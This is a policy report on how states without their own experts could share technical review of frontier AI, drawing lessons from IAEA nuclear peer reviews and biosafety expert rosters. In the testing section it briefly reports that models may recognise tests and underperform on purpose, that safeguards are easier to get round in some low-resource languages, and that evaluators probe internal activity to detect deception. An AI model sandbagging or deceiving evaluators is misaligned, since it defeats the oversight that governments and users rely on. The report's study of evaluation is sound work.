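# Shared international technical review of frontier AI for states without their own experts

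## Why some states cannot assess frontier AI, and what a shared review body does

A shared review body is a technical organisation that serves several states by assessing a risk or checking someone else's assessment of it. Nuclear safety and biosafety have had such bodies for decades, largely because many countries that want a reactor or import modified crops employ few people who could judge them without outside help. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises the same problem. Governments bring these models into clinics, schools and offices, but most have no staff who can judge whether a given model is safe to use there.

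A ministry may need to assess a frontier model because its government has agreed to use it. In February 2026, Rwanda's government signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic agreed to support the Ministry of Health's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal mortality. It also gave government developers access to Claude, with training and credits. Anthropic's announcement and the one from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*, give much the same account, and neither mentions who, if anyone, tests the models for these uses. The omission proves little, since press releases seldom discuss testing and Rwanda may well have people who can do it.

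Suppose, though, that a smaller country's health ministry receives a similar offer and has nobody who can assess it. The model would answer questions from nurses in rural clinics. An official can type in twenty questions and get twenty sensible answers, but this will not show how often the model errs over thousands of questions, whether its safeguards hold against a persistent user, or how well it works in the nurses' language. Such a country is a state without expertise, meaning that its own officials and institutes cannot assess the technology unaided.

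Professional testing goes much further than twenty questions, and it has become hard even for specialists. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty scientists that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, explains why in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. Models may have memorised published test questions during training, so testers have to write new ones and keep them private. On a growing number of older tests, the leading models all score near the top, so the results no longer distinguish between them. Some models may recognise a test and perform worse on purpose. Testing an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks on its own) also requires building a working environment for it to act in, which costs much more than writing a set of questions.

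### Evidence, assessment and decision

Before the nurses get their model, people have to do three jobs. The first is to supply evidence, such as test results, records of how the model was trained, and reports of failures after release. The developer, meaning the company or agency that makes the technology, holds most of this evidence. The second job is risk assessment, the technical judgment of how likely and how serious a harm is. The third is to decide whether to accept the risk.

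The assessment is the easiest part for states to share. A method for measuring how often a model recommends a dangerous dose works as well for Malawi as for Fiji. A team that has built the method can run it for twenty governments at little more than the cost of running it for one.

A shared body can gather only some of the evidence it needs by itself. It can run its own tests if the developer lets it, but the developer has to supply the training records, and some evidence exists only in the countries that will use the model. The panel's report gives a medical example in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned a sentence telling a patient about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. The example concerns translation, and newer models may do better, but a tester in London or Singapore would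 not have noticed the mistake. A later brief by the same panel, summarised on the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* page, adds that users can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. It recommends test sets that native speakers help to write. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without understanding the local setting, and not only in a few laboratories in the United States or China.

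Each state makes its own decision. Given the same assessment, a country with very few doctors might reasonably accept a medical AI system with an error rate that a country with many doctors would refuse. Governments can hand decisions to a common authority by treaty, as European Union members sometimes do, but that is a far larger step than sharing a technical review.

A shared assessment is easier to trust if its evaluators are independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those free to use their own judgment on methods and findings, and to publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. It adds that they must be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and that their institution must last long enough to keep doing so. An evaluator may meet one of these conditions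 without the others. For example, a university team can be free to publish whatever it likes and still lose its access when its free credits run out.

### Five kinds of shared body

Existing bodies divide the work in different ways.

| Kind of body | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Panel that summarises research | Reads published work and reports what scientists agree and disagree on | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
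| Peer review mission | Sends foreign experts to a state, at its invitation, to compare its practice with agreed standards | Teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency that visit national nuclear regulators |
| Roster of experts on call | Keeps a list of specialists whom a state can ask for help with a particular case | The roster under the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on trade in living modified organisms (living organisms altered by modern biotechnology) |
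| Standing assessor | Reviews each product on behalf of all its members | The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses modified crops before the European Commission and EU governments decide on them |
| Network of national testers | Links government laboratories that compare methods and test together | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

These differ greatly in how useful they are to the health ministry considering its offer. A panel can tell the ministry what research has found about models in general, but not whether to admit a model released last month. Speed is part of the problem. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and even the UN's AI panel, which reports annually, relies on studies that others have already finished.

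A peer review mission examines the ministry's rules, staff and procedures as a regulator. A ministry that has none of these gets a useful list of things to build, but it still has to decide whether to accept the offer. A roster supplies an expert, but the ministry has to know what to ask, and the expert has no more access to the model than any other customer.

The ministry wants an answer about this model, and a standing assessor comes closest to giving one, but it is expensive and depends on a steady supply of evidence from developers. The network of testers runs tests on real models. Its members are AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models (some have since changed their names, as the network itself did in late 2025). A country without an institute can only read what the members publish.

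### How large the gap is

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the plainest figures on who makes the technology. They are for 2025.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Two countries produced 94 of the 107 models, or 88 per cent. Private firms worldwide produced 91 per cent of the notable models. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so concentration is probably higher among frontier models. The panel says that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The computing figures cover only clusters known to researchers.

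The panel writes that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Its forty members broadly agree on this judgment, but it is not based on a count of countries. Consistent with that judgment, the panel also reports that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the technology and adapt their rules to it.

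Nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of governments with a working test body, and the closest substitute is the membership of the testers' network. Adan and colleagues count ten institutes, nine national ones and the EU's AI Office, while *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) gives eleven. The UN has 193 member states. Membership misses some testers, since China and India have institutes outside the network, and it may include institutes that do not test. Adan and colleagues checked the published records of the network's three joint tests and found that eight of the ten members had run a model in at least one, but found no sign that Canada or Kenya, the only African member, had done so.

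The UN also supports a network of 27 AI capacity-building centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), but nothing in the report suggests that these centres test frontier models.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a broader survey by the World Internet Conference, scored the public arrangements that 24 countries had in place by the end of August 2026 on 22 indicators. Most countries did best on institutions and organisation (laws, agencies and coordinating committees) and worse on technical safety and evaluation, and on verifying that companies comply. A government can evidently set up an AI office well before it has anyone who can test a model. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The report warns that its sample is not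 a ranking and supports no conclusion about other countries. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were among the contributors, which is a reason for some care, although the finding is not flattering to anyone.

Many governments could afford their own institute but would struggle to staff it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* puts the average budget of existing institutes at 10 million dollars, with a few dozen staff each. A few dozen specialists in each of 193 states comes to several thousand, and industry hires most of the people who qualify. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the share of AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42 per cent in 2011 to under 20 per cent in 2022, by which time more than 70 per cent went to industry. This scarcity is the best argument for pooling, because twenty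 governments that can find two good specialists each could staff an institute together.

### Developers, host states and access

Even forty good reviewers need access to what they are reviewing. Their depth of access is how much they can examine. With the shallowest access, they use the model as any customer does, sending questions and reading replies. With deeper access, they can test a version from before release or study the numerical activity inside the model while it answers. The deepest access includes the developer's internal data and records.

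Some questions require deeper access to a model. One method for detecting deception is to train a second, simple program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them more access than its customers get. The panel says that the law currently compels some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

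Developer concentration means that very few developers, in very few countries, control the technology and the evidence about it. When there are only four or five developers, a review body that turns away the secretive ones denies its members a large part of what is on offer, and the developers know this. The members would lose little if fifty companies made comparable models.

The host state, where a developer works, can also allow or block access by law, whatever the developer prefers. The panel expects national security to restrict access to the most powerful models. In 2026 the United States lifted export restrictions on Anthropic's models after a three-week dispute, according to a headline in *ООН закликає змінити розвиток ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Kanal. For each model, a shared body may therefore need permission from both a company and a government that its members do not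 control.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and study them without asking. Downloading the weights does not give a reviewer the training data or the developer's own records. Publishing them also makes the risk of misuse harder to manage, because the developer can do little to stop it afterward.

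Closed models leave a shared body exposed to common-source error, a mistake that all reviewers make because they rely on the same evidence. If the developer's medical test left out a drug that clinics in one region use every day, ten reviewers who read the results will all miss the problem, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Adding experts helps with errors of judgment but not with gaps in the evidence.

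A shared body might also get more answers from developers. A developer that can ignore one small ministry has more reason to respond to a body that represents forty governments, at least if those governments are valuable customers and are prepared to refuse its products together.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The EU's AI Office acts for 27 states, but the many other states that need frontier models assessed have no standing body to do it. The UN panel describes the institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic". Evidence on whether pooled review would work therefore has to come from related fields and partial attempts.

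Nuclear and biosafety reviews have left records, such as mission reports and requests to rosters of experts. These show how often states used a review body, what it told them, and sometimes whether they acted on it. They can rarely show that a review prevented an accident. Case histories are better at showing how reviews worked, including who held the data, who asked for it, and what happened after a refusal. But people write up the memorable cases, so the number of failures in the literature doesn't show how often reviews fail.

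Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much a tenth expert adds when all ten have read the same file, but they cannot show whether real experts behave as assumed. Joint tests of AI can show whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same model, and who did which part of the work. Only three such exercises have been published so far, all among governments that chose to take part. The events of 2026, when governments sought access to the strongest AI models, bear most directly on the question, but they are recent and few, and most accounts come from companies and governments that had something at stake.

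## How international nuclear reviews help countries new to nuclear power

A country buying its first nuclear reactor has much the same problem as the health ministry with its AI model. Foreign engineers designed the reactor, the seller knows far more about it than anyone in the government, and a bad decision could hurt many people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards, has helped such countries for decades. Each country's own regulator has to license its reactors, so most of the IAEA's help goes into preparing new regulators to do so.

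### Borrowing an experienced regulator's review

The clearest account of the method is *Licensing the First Nuclear Power Plant* (INSAG-26), a 2012 report by INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group of senior safety experts. The report starts with a scheduling problem. A regulator that has already supervised research reactors typically needs about seven years to learn to assess a power reactor, and one without that background may need longer. But in the IAEA's standard timetable, only about four years pass between the decision to adopt nuclear power and the contract for the first plant, and the application for a construction licence follows soon after.

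INSAG lists nine jobs for the regulator of a first plant:

1. Establish the licensing framework.
2. Approve the site.
3. Understand the safety evaluation of the reference plant.
4. Review the design.
5. Issue a construction permit.
6. Oversee manufacturing and construction.
7. Oversee commissioning, when engineers test the finished plant and bring it into operation.
8. Issue an operating licence.
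9. Oversee operation.

The newcomer can manage the rest of the work because it has a reference plant, a reactor of essentially the same design that an experienced regulator has already licensed. It can learn from that regulator's safety evaluation report instead of starting from scratch.

The newcomer first studies the rules and procedures that the experienced regulator used and compares them with its own. This shows where it lacks rules or staff. INSAG advises it to follow the same regulatory approach if national law allows, because the experienced regulator's work is most useful to a regulator that asks the same questions.

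The newcomer's regulator then works through the safety evaluation report, with help from the experienced regulator, and decides which findings can support the construction licence. Its own few specialists concentrate on whatever differs from the reference plant. The new site may have stronger earthquakes, warmer cooling water, more people living nearby, or a power grid that runs at 50 hertz instead of 60. Engineers often have to modify the design to suit these conditions, and somebody has to assess each modification because it can affect safety. Where the regulator has no specialist in a subject, it hires a technical support organisation, an outside institute or firm that does safety analysis for regulators.

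In the last stage, which lasts through construction, the regulator trains its staff until they can review the final safety analysis in detail, including the parts where they earlier relied on someone else's assessment. INSAG wants them to reach this level by commissioning at the latest. It advises newcomers against a single licence for both construction and operation, which American rules allow, because the regulator would then need its full skills at the start. INSAG expects the regulator to need strong outside support with anything abnormal for the first few years after the plant opens.

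An appendix estimates how much of an existing assessment a country new to nuclear power could use for each chapter of its safety analysis. These are some of the estimates.

| Subject | Share of the existing assessment that a newcomer could use |
|---|---|
| General design, plant systems, operating limits, radiation protection | 90% or more |
| Accident analysis, commissioning, operating procedures, environmental effects | 70% or more |
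| Emergency preparedness, decommissioning | 50% or more |
| Site | Little or none |

INSAG does not explain how it reached these expert judgments, but the pattern makes sense. A pump works the same way in Korea and in Abu Dhabi, so both can use the same review of it, but geological faults have to be assessed at each site. Similarly, countries could probably share a review of how well an AI model resists misuse by a determined expert, but would probably need a local review of how well it performs in the nurses' language.

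A newcomer that adopts 90 per cent of an existing assessment also adopts any mistakes in that part. INSAG recommends two partial remedies for this common-source error. For accident analysis, the newcomer should have contacts with support organisations that can check the vendor's calculations independently. The regulator should also review the borrowed parts before the plant operates. By then the country will have spent billions, and INSAG expects pressure to start the plant quickly, so finding a mistake at that stage would be very unwelcome.

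The strategy also depends on access to the vendor's documents. INSAG advises governments to write the regulator's right to information into both the law and the contract with the vendor. It reports that documents are much easier to get if vendors learn what the regulator will require before the country chooses a reactor. Buyers have the most influence while sellers are still competing for the order, so this advice is also useful to any ministry about to sign an agreement with an AI company.

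Some countries new to nuclear power struggle even to use outside help. The IAEA group cites a survey in which new regulators had hired staff late, had too little money for outside support, or knew too little to adapt another country's rules. A regulator needs a few competent staff of its own before it can make good use of outside experts.

### What IAEA missions examine

A newcomer can also ask the IAEA to compare a reactor design with the agency's safety standards. INSAG calls this a valuable starting point but warns that such assistance is "generic in nature and cannot replace the detailed review" that a licence requires. The country still needs someone to review the specific plant at its specific site.

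The IAEA offers design reviews alongside many other services. Its brochure *Supporting Member States* lists 17 services in nuclear safety and security, all available only at a state's request. By the time the brochure was published, the agency had carried out more than 1,200 reviews and advisory visits. A country new to nuclear power is most likely to encounter these three kinds of review, the first of which is not on the brochure's list.

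| Review | What the team examines |
|---|---|
| Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR) | Whether the country has the laws, institutions, finance and staff for a nuclear programme |
| Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) | Whether the regulator and the laws behind it meet IAEA standards |
| Technical Safety Review (TSR) | Technical documents, such as a reactor's design or accident analysis |

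An INIR mission reviews a country's whole nuclear power programme. In a 2018 interview with Nuclear Engineering International, an IAEA official said that a team of ten to twelve people covers 19 subjects, from energy planning to procurement. A country can invite a team while it is still deciding whether to build, again when it is ready to seek a contract, and a third time when the plant is nearly ready to run. By the time of the interview, the agency had sent 23 missions to 17 countries.

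An IRRS mission is a peer review in which regulators examine another regulator. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set out the procedure. The government asks for a mission, usually two or three years ahead, and agrees the scope with the IAEA. A full mission covers ten core subjects, including inspection, enforcement and emergency planning. A government that leaves out particular agencies or facilities normally gets a "limited scope" mission. Countries still preparing to build a first plant answer an extra set of questions about their progress.

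Before the team arrives, the regulator assesses itself against IAEA standards and drafts a plan to correct the problems it finds. This takes a lot of work. Participants at a 2023 workshop on lessons from the missions noted that the IAEA had cut the number of self-assessment questions by 75 per cent (IAEA, *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*).

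The team consists mostly of senior regulators from other countries, one of whom leads it. The IAEA assembled 20 regulators from 17 countries and four of its own staff for a 2025 mission to China, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. The team spends up to two weeks interviewing officials, visiting sites and comparing what it finds with the standards. It makes a recommendation where the country falls short of an IAEA safety requirement, and a suggestion where the country could do better by following the agency's less binding guidance. It also records good practices for others to copy.

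The host country comments on a draft before the agency sends the final report. Japan's most recent mission ended on 6 February 2026 and the report arrived on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). A follow-up team normally comes two to four years after the first to see what the country has done, and the agency recommends repeating the cycle every ten years.

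The brochure defines a peer as someone who took no part in the original work and has at least the technical expertise it required. Peers should also be free from funding pressures "to the extent practical". A country with thirty regulators could not meet these sensible conditions from its own staff.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) followed INSAG's strategy closely and had the money to do it well. It founded its nuclear regulator in 2009 and that December, after a competitive tender, chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah. Ian Grant, the regulator's former deputy director general of operations, described what happened next in a talk, which World Nuclear News covers in detail in *UAE regulatory experience provides lessons for SMR deployment* (2020).

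The construction licence application ran to 9,000 pages. The regulator reviewed it with the equivalent of about 30 full-time staff of its own and a similar number of people from technical support organisations in the United States and Europe. If it lacked a specialist the review needed, such as a fire protection engineer, it hired one. The regulator's own experienced staff led each piece of work, and it kept responsibility for the decisions.

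The reference plant was Shin Kori, in South Korea. Korean regulators supplied translated copies of their safety evaluation reports, held workshops to explain them and answered questions through an online system. The application marked which parts of the design matched the Korean plant and which did not. The UAE regulator used the Korean assessment to support its own for the matching parts. It reviewed the plant independently wherever the site, design or operation differed. It wrote up its conclusions in 223 sections.

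Grant says later licences took far less effort because the staff had learned from the first. The first reactor started up in August 2020, eleven years after the country founded its regulator. Grant was describing his own organisation's work, so he mentions few failures, but his details on staffing numbers and the division of labour are specific enough to be useful.

The UAE also invited the IAEA repeatedly. The official who spoke to Nuclear Engineering International named six missions, including an IRRS mission, reviews of emergency planning and physical security, and an INIR mission due that June. The official added that the IAEA "is not an international regulator". People who propose an IAEA for AI sometimes overlook this. The missions advised the UAE on its institutions, but for the detailed assessment of the reactor, the UAE relied on Korean documents, hired specialists and the regulator's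 own staff.

By 2025 a regulator from the UAE was on the team that reviewed China. That is about the best outcome such a programme could produce. It is also unusual. INSAG said in 2012 that many newcomers might not bring in as much international expertise as the UAE had.

### Bangladesh and the seller's home country

Bangladesh's first reactor, Rooppur-1, began supplying electricity on 17 November 2026. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, built it and is building a second at the same site. The two reactors cost about 13 billion dollars, and a Russian state loan covers 90 per cent of that, according to Reuters' *Bangladesh's first nuclear plant starts supplying power, builder Rosatom says* (2026). Rosatom is also the general designer, according to News Ghana's *Bangladesh Loads Nuclear Fuel, Joins World's Atomic Power Nations* (2026). Reactors of this type already run in Russia and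 Belarus.

Under INSAG's strategy, the experienced regulator for such a plant is Russia's Rostekhnadzor, because it licensed the design first. Russia then lends the money and is home to both the seller and the regulator whose judgment the newcomer most needs.

Bangladesh did have other help. Prothom Alo's *Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant first unit gets commissioning license* reports that the country's regulator licensed fuel loading in April 2026 on the basis of reviews by "national and international regulatory agencies", but does not name them. The regulator authorised the start of power operation later in the year, according to Arab News' *Bangladesh bets on atomic energy as power starts up in first*. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) lists a January 2025 review by an agency team of the plant's deterministic safety analysis, which calculates how a reactor behaves in specified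 accidents. That review was an outside check on an important part of the safety case, though by INSAG's own account it was no substitute for a licensing review.

The UAE also depended on the seller's home regulator. It learned about its reactor largely from Korean officials, so it might have missed anything they overlooked. But it could pay American and European specialists who were independent of Korea, and it had chosen among competing bidders. A country that borrows most of the price from the seller's government is less able to object when a document is missing.

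Without a second source, Bangladesh would find it hard to tell whether Russian regulators were giving it good advice. That does not mean their advice was bad. They have good reasons to be careful, since reactors of the same type run in Russia.

Many other newcomers may end up in the same position. Reuters reports that Rosatom "dominates" the export market, with projects under way or contracted in Asia, Africa, Europe and the Middle East. But South Korea's sale to the UAE shows that buyers may have a choice. A public authority in the seller's country has also already examined the reactor in depth and written down its reasons, which it may be willing to share with the buyer. Buyers of frontier AI rarely have this advantage.

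### What the record of missions shows

The IAEA carried out more than eighty IRRS missions between 2006 and 2016, counting follow-ups, according to its *IRRS Worldwide*. In 2023 it expected to reach 150 by the end of 2024. The agency reports that it conducted six new missions and two follow-ups in the year to June 2025. The hosts included Ghana and Thailand, neither of which has a nuclear power plant. One of the six new missions reviewed the IAEA's own internal regulator.

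Countries that invite a team back have usually acted on most of its advice. By 2013, Britain had closed 31 of the 32 recommendations and suggestions from its 2009 mission, according to *The IRRS completed its third mission on 9 October 2013*, a page from ONR, the British nuclear regulator. France had dealt with 14 of 16 recommendations from 2014 by its follow-up, according to World Nuclear News's *IAEA commends commitments of member states*. Britain had closed a smaller share of its 2019 recommendations, 19 of 24, by early 2024, according to the UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety*. The three rates are 97, 88 and 79 per cent, though the first also includes suggestions.

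A review team may close a recommendation before the country has finished acting on it. In 2025, a follow-up team in Spain found that the country had adequately addressed 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from 2018, but the team closed some of them on the basis of progress, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework*.

The agency has analysed the results of two related services in a similar way. Teams reviewing the operation of nuclear power plants found over 95 per cent of issues "resolved or in satisfactory progress" across 35 follow-ups between 2012 and 2018, according to World Nuclear News's *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. For research reactors, the IAEA's *Safety improvements found after follow-up INSARR missions (2010-2020)* puts the figure at about 90 per cent, again counting significant progress as well as completion.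 In both cases, the IAEA was judging responses to its own advice. It also says its plant missions do not try to evaluate a plant's overall safety.

The records support the conclusion that regulators and operators take the advice seriously. They provide much less evidence about whether the advice made anyone safer, because a regulator can close every recommendation about its management manual and still miss a badly designed pump.

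Public statements about the missions do little to distinguish strong regulators from weak ones. The team that visited Kenya in 2025 found a "strong commitment" to safety, though the country has no nuclear installations (World Nuclear News, *Kenya shows strong commitment to nuclear and radiation safety*). Dalton (2026), in *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*, reports the same phrase about Belgium, which has run power reactors for half a century. The teams do criticise, however, and told China that its regulator's staffing must keep up with a fast-growing industry (World Nuclear News, *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*).

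The host countries are also self-selected. A government that expects a humiliating report can choose not to request a mission, and one that does request a mission is probably already trying to improve. European Union members would make a fairer sample because they have to host a mission every ten years.

Severe accidents are so rare that, even with a perfect sample, 20 years of experience can barely distinguish missions that halve the risk from missions that do nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that without missions the world would have one severe accident per 5,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Some 400 reactors running for 20 years would then produce 1.6 accidents on average, or 0.8 if missions halved the risk at every reactor. The world has had one such accident since the IRRS began in 2006. If accidents happen independently, the chance of exactly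 one is about 32 per cent if missions do nothing and 36 per cent if they halve the risk.

The IAEA accepts in its guidelines that there is "no absolute measure" of how adequate and effective national systems are, but it calls a peer review "a good indication" of how effective a country's oversight is. Japan is the hardest case for that claim.

### Japan before and after 2011

An IRRS team visited Japan in June 2007, less than four years before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. The team found that Japan had a comprehensive legal and governmental framework for nuclear safety. It judged NISA independent in practice and suggested that the law could make this clearer. It also recommended that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear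 Safety Commission.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its power supplies, and three reactors melted down. In 2012 an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had not been independent of the industry or of its own ministry. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but the regulators had not made the company fix the problem.

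The 2007 team was therefore right to examine the regulator's independence, but its conclusion was too reassuring. A regulator can defer to industry without this showing in its laws, procedures or organisation chart. The team had six days and got much of its information from the agency it was reviewing. IRRS teams also do not assess whether the sea wall at a particular plant is high enough. A technical review of the site might have found the problem if the reviewers had seen TEPCO's own tsunami estimates.

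Being active in the international system did not protect Japan either. In October 2010, five months before the accident, a Japanese expert was deputy leader of the team that reviewed the American regulator, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2010). The expert's task was to assess another country's system, so this is not a criticism of their work.

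The team did notice that the division of roles was unclear and that the law did not adequately address independence. Japan might have been better off acting on both points sooner, so the case does not prove that peer reviews are useless. In 2012, Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator outside the ministry that had housed NISA. The IAEA added questions about the lessons of Fukushima to later missions, then dropped the separate set in 2018 after writing those lessons into its safety requirements. Still, a government that had read only the 2007 report would have had little reason to worry about Japan's regulator, which is a serious failure in a review meant partly to indicate how effective a regulator is.

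### Joint reviews of small reactors

A team that visits a regulator learns about a reactor's design only secondhand, but some regulators have begun to examine designs together, mainly because of small modular reactors. Manufacturers hope to build these reactors in factories and sell nearly identical units to many countries, which they could not do if each country's regulator demanded its own changes.

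Manufacturers want to take shared review furthest. A working group of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, wants design approval by one competent authority to count in other countries. Grant, who had seen the UAE share assessments with Korea, called such sharing only the first level of this approach. In the talk that World Nuclear News covered, he also insisted that a regulator accountable to its own public must ultimately make its own assessment.

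By the end of 2024, regulators in the IAEA's harmonisation initiative had drafted procedures for sharing information, jointly reviewing a design before anyone applies for a licence, and using or joining one another's reviews. According to the IAEA, they have since started to pilot these procedures and outline a "global regulatory review framework". Workshops for countries new to nuclear power have taken place in Rio de Janeiro, Mumbai and Cape Town. The IAEA's own teams also reviewed two small reactor designs in late 2024, a Korean concept and an American design by NuScale, but they did so at a state's request and without several regulators sharing the work.

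In 2022 and 2023 the French, Finnish and Czech regulators jointly examined selected safety topics in Nuward, a small reactor that the French company EDF was developing. Each compared the design with its own country's rules, and none had to accept the others' conclusions. Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands joined for a second phase. Poland had no nuclear power plant, and joining let its regulator question the designer alongside experienced colleagues years before it might have to license one, while EDF could still change the design cheaply. In 2024 EDF dropped that version of Nuward for a simpler one, which limits how much of the review anyone can reuse.

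## How biosafety experts are pooled for countries importing modified organisms

Buying a reactor is one very large decision that a country has years to prepare for, whereas importing modified crops involves a series of smaller ones. The environment ministry handling them may have only a biologist or two for the work. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003, gives importing countries the right to assess a living modified organism before the first shipment arrives. The treaty's more than 170 members, called Parties, have tried several ways to share the experts needed for these assessments.

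### What an importing country has to decide

Suppose a company wants to sell Bt maize seed to a country where nobody has planted modified maize before. Bt maize carries a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Under the Protocol, the government must receive notice of the shipment and information about the maize, including a risk assessment. It then has 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent. Article 15 requires the government to base its decision on a risk assessment, and Article 16 covers how it should manage the risks. Grain for eating or processing goes through a lighter procedure than seed for planting.

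The method is in the treaty's Annex III. Gaugitsch (2016), in *Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, divides it into five steps, which might go like this for the maize:

1. Identify possible harms. The protein might kill butterflies as well as pests, or the maize might cross with wild relatives.
2. Estimate how likely each harm is, given how the country's farmers would grow the maize and what lives near their fields.
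3. Estimate how serious each harm would be. Losing a few common butterflies at the edge of a field matters less than losing a rare species.
4. Combine these estimates into an overall risk.
5. Recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. Farmers could, for example, plant a strip of ordinary maize between the Bt maize and a nature reserve.

A harm found in a laboratory experiment can be very unlikely in the field. In 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University fed monarch butterfly caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen, and nearly half died within four days. Other researchers then measured how much pollen lands on milkweed in and around maize fields. Caterpillars there rarely met a harmful dose from the most widely planted varieties, and in 2001 the researchers judged the risk to the monarch population negligible. Pollen from one less common variety was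 much more toxic, and that variety left the market.

An importing country could reuse some of this work, since the protein is equally toxic to a monarch anywhere. But the country may have other butterflies that feed closer to the maize. It may also have a wild relative that can cross with maize, such as teosinte in Mexico. Under Annex III, assessors should therefore assess each case separately for the place where the organism is likely to live. They should not treat a lack of knowledge as proof of either safety or danger. If they are unsure, they can ask for more information or recommend monitoring after release.

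The company that developed a modified crop supplies most of the data, because it has the seed, the gene sequence and the results of its own trials. Article 15 of the Cartagena Protocol lets the importing government require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. The environment ministry still needs someone who can tell a good study from a poor one and who knows what to ask next. No treaty gives a health ministry a comparable right to make an AI developer assess its model at its own expense.

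A 2012 report by the treaty's secretariat found that only 46 Parties, 32 per cent of those that answered, had ever assessed a modified organism intended for release into the environment.

| Group of countries | Share that had carried out such an assessment |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 89% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 37% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 26% |
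| Africa | 12% |
| Least developed countries | 8% |
| Small island developing states | 5% |

The last two groups overlap with the regional ones. One reason is that 86 Parties had never received an application to import a modified organism. A ministry with no applications has little reason to train assessors, so it is unprepared when the first one arrives.

Foreign aid paid for laws more readily than for skills. By 2005 the Global Environment Facility, the fund that finances the treaty's work in poorer countries, had reached 142 countries. Most of its projects helped governments design a national biosafety framework, meaning the laws, procedures and offices for handling applications. The Global Environment Facility's *Evaluation of GEF's Support to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2005) found that these projects had promoted real progress, but that in some areas the money covered only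 introductory training. The projects were supposed to take 18 months and looked likely to need 28 to 30. Seven years later, many Parties still seemed to be at a fairly early stage with their frameworks, according to the secretariat's head, whose speech appears in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2012). (The Convention is the Protocol's parent treaty.)

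### A roster that hardly anyone used

Governments expected this shortage, so when they adopted the Protocol in January 2000, they also created a roster of biosafety experts to help developing countries and former communist countries with assessments and decisions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2004 decision, *Capacity-building (Roster of experts)*, sets out how the roster was to work.

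Governments nominate the experts, and the 2004 rules advised each government to name no more than 50, with at most five in any one specialism. A country that wants help chooses an expert from the list and agrees the terms, and the secretariat will suggest names on request. The expert works in a personal capacity, declares any conflict of interest and can decline the job. The final advice goes on the treaty's public website, except for confidential information. The country alone is responsible for its decision.

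Experts may work for free, or their employers may lend them. Otherwise the country has to pay. Countries could apply to a voluntary fund for the money, which offered up to 20,000 dollars per request and 50,000 dollars per country per year. They had to apply 60 days before the work began, and received half the money after signing an agreement and half after handing in the expert's report. For 20,000 dollars, a ministry might get a specialist for a few weeks, which is enough for a second opinion on the maize but not for a team to review it.

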